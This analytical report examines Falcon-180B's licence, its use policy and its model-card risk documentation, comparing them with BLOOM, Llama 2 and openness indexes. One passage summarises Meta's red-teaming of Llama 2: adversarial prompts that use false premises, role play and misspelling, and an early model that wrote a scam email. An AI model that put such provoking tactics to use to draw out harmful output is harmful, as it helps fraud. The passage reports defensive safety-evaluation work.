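Tarkowski did not object to the use policy itself. He called limits on behaviour a "vital licensing innovation" and wanted them judged separately from the hosting rule. He also co-wrote *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), which reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences with behavioural-use clauses by the end of 2023. These licences let developers share their work while prohibiting the uses they consider most harmful.

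The best argument for acceptable use policies is that most users are not criminals. Klyman expects companies to comply because they dislike legal risk, and thinks a clear policy can discourage misuse even if nobody enforces it. Chae and colleagues found a use policy for only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, and argue that such policies have little force unless developers write them into the licence. To its credit, TII had written its policy into the licence in 2023 and required distributors to pass the terms on.

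Supporters of open source reply that people should be free to run software for any purpose. A practical objection is that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking", as McDuff and colleagues, who favour use restrictions, concede in their 2025 paper.

The legal basis for these restrictions is also weak. TII's licence is mainly a copyright licence, but copyright normally requires a human author, and a computer calculates a model's weights during training. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, people may not need TII's permission to copy them. The 2024 law article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* concludes that many such restrictions are probably unenforceable. TII might still have a contract with someone who clicked to accept the terms, but perhaps not with someone who got the files from a friend.

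Use policies can also hinder safety research, since testers often have to provoke the output that a policy forbids. TII's policy is better than many for researchers, though it has no explicit exemption for them. Its third and fourth clauses forbid generating falsehoods to harm people and using the model to defame or harass them, and a researcher who measures how often Falcon-180B produces libel is doing neither.

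This debate matters fairly little for Falcon-180B, because so much of the policy repeats the law. Fraudsters already face prosecution, and the risk that TII might sue as well is unlikely to deter them. The policy could matter more for harmful uses that are legal, but TII named few of those. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* recommends that legislators decide which uses of AI to ban, and that developers put more effort into technical safeguards than into contracts.

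## How outsiders judged the documentation, and TII's later cards

Open Future's critique concerned the licence. Two researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands examined the Falcon models' documentation more systematically, but they scored how much TII had disclosed, not how well it had described the risks. A better way to judge the risk documentation is to compare the card with other developers' cards and with Meta's safety tests of two smaller Falcon models.

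### Scores for openness

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, assessed 40 text generators whose makers described them as open. They scored each on 14 dimensions, with one point for open, half a point for partial and nothing for closed. They used only what the makers had published. Anyone could submit a judgement with a link to the evidence, and an expert reviewed each judgement before it counted.

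*How Open Are Open Models?* (2024) gave Falcon-40B-Instruct, TII's chat version of the smaller model, two open marks and five partial ones, or 4.5 points out of 14. In the online version of the table, which the researchers continued to update, Falcon-180B-Chat scored 3.5 and ranked joint 37th of 45 models.

| Dimension | Falcon-40B-Instruct | Falcon-180B-Chat | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Closed | Closed | Closed |
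| Base model's training data | Partial | Partial | Closed |
| Base model's weights | Open | Partial | Partial |
| Fine-tuning data | Partial | Partial | Closed |
| Fine-tuned weights | Closed | Partial | Partial |
| Licence | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Documentation of code | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Documentation of architecture | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Preprint | Partial | Partial | Partial |
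| Peer-reviewed paper | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Model card | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Datasheet for the training data | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Software package | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Programming interface | Closed | Closed | Partial |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The two Falcon models received the same marks for documentation. The larger one scored lower overall because TII had dropped the open-source licence and, presumably, because users now had to accept conditions before downloading the weights.

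Two of the marks are debatable. TII had published the weights of Falcon-40B-Instruct on Hugging Face, so marking them "closed" is puzzling. The "closed" mark for the datasheet also seems harsh, since Penedo and colleagues had answered a set of standard questions about RefinedWeb in June 2023.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse rated Falcon-180B-Chat's model card "partial". They give full marks to cards with comprehensive information on architecture, training, tuning and evaluation, so the rating has little to do with risk. They mention safety evaluation when they introduce the documentation category, but don't score it separately in any of the 14 dimensions. A developer could therefore get full marks for a card that mentioned no hazards. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse were stricter with image generators, checking whether the makers had documented watermarks and prompt filters.

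They also cite TII as an example of "release by blogpost", which means announcing a model in a blog post or press release, with favourable benchmark tables, and avoiding the scrutiny that comes with scientific publication. They call the model "Falcon 70B", which does not exist. Their link leads to a copy of TII's website saved on 6 September 2023, the day TII announced Falcon-180B, so they may have meant either that model or Falcon-40B. The criticism was fair in September, when TII had only promised a paper, but less so after Almazrouei and colleagues published a long and detailed one in November, although the index still lists no peer-reviewed paper.

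*Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), an earlier version of the survey, covered 15 projects in June 2023, before Falcon-180B came out. Liesenfeld and her colleagues pointed out that TII advertised its Falcon models for commercial use while using Baize, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT had generated by talking to itself. Baize's creators had prohibited commercial use, so a company that trusted TII's description could have ended up in a legal dispute. TII chose other collections for Falcon-180B-Chat, but the chat card does not give their terms either, so a careful company would have to look them up.

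### Were thin risk sections normal?

TII's card covers risk more fully than most cards on Hugging Face, since it discusses both limitations and misuse. *What's documented in AI?* analysed 32,111 cards from October 2022 and found a limitations section in only 17.4% of them. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, the figure was 39%. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed misuse.

TII's section on bias, risks and limitations is brief, though, at 53 words. Among the 1,000 most-downloaded models, limitations sections averaged 151 words where cards included them.

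Counting headings also makes the field's documentation look better than it is, because developers can leave a section practically empty. According to *RiskRAG* (2025), only about 64,000 of 450,000 cards had a risk-related section in July 2024. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined 64,116 such cards and found no substantive information about risk in 54,448 of them. That left fewer than 10,000, or about 2% of all cards, and removing duplicates reduced them to 2,672.

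In a 2022 snapshot, 367 of 4,546 cards with risk sections (8%) lacked real content. Two years later, 85% did. One likely reason is that more developers started from a template and never filled it in.

TII's card would probably be in the 2%, since it mentions stereotypes and a limited range of languages. But *The AI Model Risk Catalog* also criticizes many of the remaining warnings as vague, repetitive or true of a large class of models, and TII's sentence about online stereotypes is a good example.

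Smaller surveys had similar results. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses. In *Ecosystem Graphs* (2024), Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues catalogued 359 models and called the discussion of intended and prohibited uses "quite uneven".

TII's card was better than the typical one, but this is a low standard for an organisation that had just used about 7 million chip-hours to train a model. Writing a fuller card would have taken very little effort by comparison. *What's documented in AI?* reports an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average and came to about 600 words. Safety tests take longer, but TII could have named foreseeable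 risks without running any.

### BLOOM and Llama 2

The fairest comparisons are with BLOOM, which was almost the same size, and Llama 2, which Meta released less than two months before Falcon-180B.

| | BLOOM (July 2022) | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Falcon-180B (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded uses | High-stakes uses, with examples, and a separate list of misuses | Illegal uses, languages other than English, anything the licence or use policy forbids | Production use without adequate risk assessment, "irresponsible or harmful" uses |
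| Risks named | Stereotypes, hateful language, sexual content, personal information, false statements and others | Inaccurate, biased or objectionable output | Stereotypes and biases, poor performance in most languages |
| People who might be affected | Three groups | None listed | None listed |
| Safety test results | None | Truthfulness and toxicity | None |
| Training data | Languages, with percentages for many, and links to a card for each dataset | "A new mix of publicly available online data" | Six kinds of source, with percentages |

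BigScience's card for BLOOM shows that a developer can be specific about how a general text generator should not be used. It rules out using the model in medicine, law, politics and finance, or to score people for jobs, education or credit. An employer planning to sort job applications could see from BLOOM's card that this use is ruled out, but would have to judge for itself from TII's card.

BigScience also excluded generating factual content and "reliable summaries", because its model produces text that looks factual but may be wrong. TII suggested fine-tuning Falcon-180B for summarisation and gave no such warning. Fine-tuning may well make summaries more accurate, but TII gave no evidence that it makes them reliable.

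The BLOOM card separates uses for which the model is unsuitable from deliberate misuse, such as spam, disinformation and impersonation. This avoids the ambiguity in Hugging Face's template. BigScience also listed people who might be affected without using the model, including people mentioned in its output and people whose work is in the training data. It recommended that developers give these people a way to send feedback, and that anyone who fine-tunes BLOOM publish an updated card.

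However, BigScience had no safety measurements. In its July 2022 card, it reported only technical measures of how well the model predicts text and promised more results later. This weakens any excuse that TII needed test results before it could write better warnings.

Meta's card has nearly the opposite strengths. It appears on Hugging Face below the text of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, and its list of excluded uses mostly refers readers to the legal terms. But Meta included toxicity and truthfulness scores for every model size and said it had tested only in English. It also gave addresses for reporting bugs and objectionable output.

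TII was more open than Meta about where its training text came from. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticised Llama 2's card for giving no detail on training data. TII named its main dataset and gave roughly correct percentages for its sources, despite the errors in its token counts.

Meta did more to find out what the text contained. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper published with the model, reports that among documents with gendered pronouns, about 51% contained "he" pronouns and 28% "she" pronouns. Among documents that mentioned a nationality, 69% included the word "American". The researchers also ran a toxicity classifier on a 10% sample of the English data, and about 0.2% of documents reached the threshold of 0.5. Penedo and colleagues gave no comparable summary figure for RefinedWeb.

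Meta, like TII, chose not to filter out toxic text aggressively. *Llama 2* explains that a model that has seen hate speech may be better at detecting it, and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. The paper adds that developers should therefore take extra safety measures before deploying the base models.

### Meta's tests of smaller Falcon models

*Llama 2* also reports results for Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic language or hate speech about different groups. The table gives the results for the base models.

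| Base model | Toxic outputs | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 14.53% | 25.95% |
| Falcon-40B | 23.44% | 40.39% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.25% | 33.29% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.10% | 41.86% |
| Llama 2 34B | 21.19% | 43.45% |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.60% | 50.18% |

In a toxicity test, Falcon-40B gave toxic output on almost a quarter of the prompts, and fewer than half of its answers to the TruthfulQA questions were both truthful and informative. Meta had published these figures by the time TII reused Falcon-40B's warnings for the 180B card. TII could have cited the figures with a sentence of explanation, or run the same two tests on the new model.

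Nobody can estimate Falcon-180B's toxicity from these results, because the rate rose by nine percentage points between the two Falcon models but rose and fell as size increased among the Llama 2 models. This is a good reason to test each model separately, and a reason against TII's decision to use the same sentence about stereotypes for Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B.

Meta was a competitor, so its tests were not neutral. On toxicity, though, Llama 2 70B did slightly worse than Falcon-40B, and Meta acknowledged that Llama 2 does not outperform other models on this measure. A more important limitation is that the researchers used an automated metric to judge what was toxic. They also used settings that make a model stick closely to its most probable words, and other settings may give different results.

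For the chat versions of Llama 2, the toxicity rate fell to 0.01% or less. Truthful and informative answers rose to 64% for the largest model. Meta had trained these versions for safety in several stages:

- Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe output, along with safe replies for the model to imitate. The prompts covered crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. Annotators tried tactics such as false premises, role play and deliberate misspelling.
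- They then compared several of the model's replies to such prompts and chose the safest. Meta used these choices to train a second model that scored replies for safety, and trained the chat model towards higher scores.
- Finally, Meta generated replies with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, and trained the model to give similar replies without the instruction.

The paper illustrates the effect with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of Meta's chat model, fine-tuned but not yet put through the second stage, wrote a story about a stranded robbery victim, while the final version refused.

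Falcon-180B-Chat might also have refused, since its fine-tuning conversations may have contained some refusals, but readers can't tell from the chat card.

### How far the base-model defence goes

One defence of TII is that a base model has no single purpose, so users have to assess the risks of whatever they build with it. Meta likewise told developers to do safety testing and tuning for their own applications. *Llama 2* also concedes that benchmarks can't show how a finished product will affect people.

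This justifies leaving part of the work to users, but it does not justify the lack of any results, because Meta gave the same advice and still tested its base models. It also doesn't explain why the exclusions are so vague. BLOOM was also a base model for research, and BigScience still named the settings in which people should not rely on it.

The defence hardly applies to Falcon-180B-Chat, which was clearly meant to answer people's questions. TII could have tested its responses to requests for medical advice or help with fraud without knowing its later applications.

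### Falcon-H1

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's table has since become the European Open Source AI Index, which covers about three times as many models. The index has an entry for Falcon-H1, a model family TII released in May 2025. The entry describes the model card as "comprehensive", but records no datasheet, training code or peer-reviewed paper. It also says that the Falcon licence is not open.

This is nominally better than the "partial" mark for Falcon-180B-Chat's card. However, a good card on the index is still one that covers architecture, training, fine-tuning and evaluation, so TII could have earned the better mark without adding anything about risk.

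Some of the evidence in the entry is also weak. The link for the model card leads to a blog address, and the links for the software package and the licence lead to pages for Falcon 3, an earlier model. For the training data, the index quotes a statement that the Falcon models rely mostly on RefinedWeb, the dataset TII introduced in 2023. That statement may not describe what TII used two years later.
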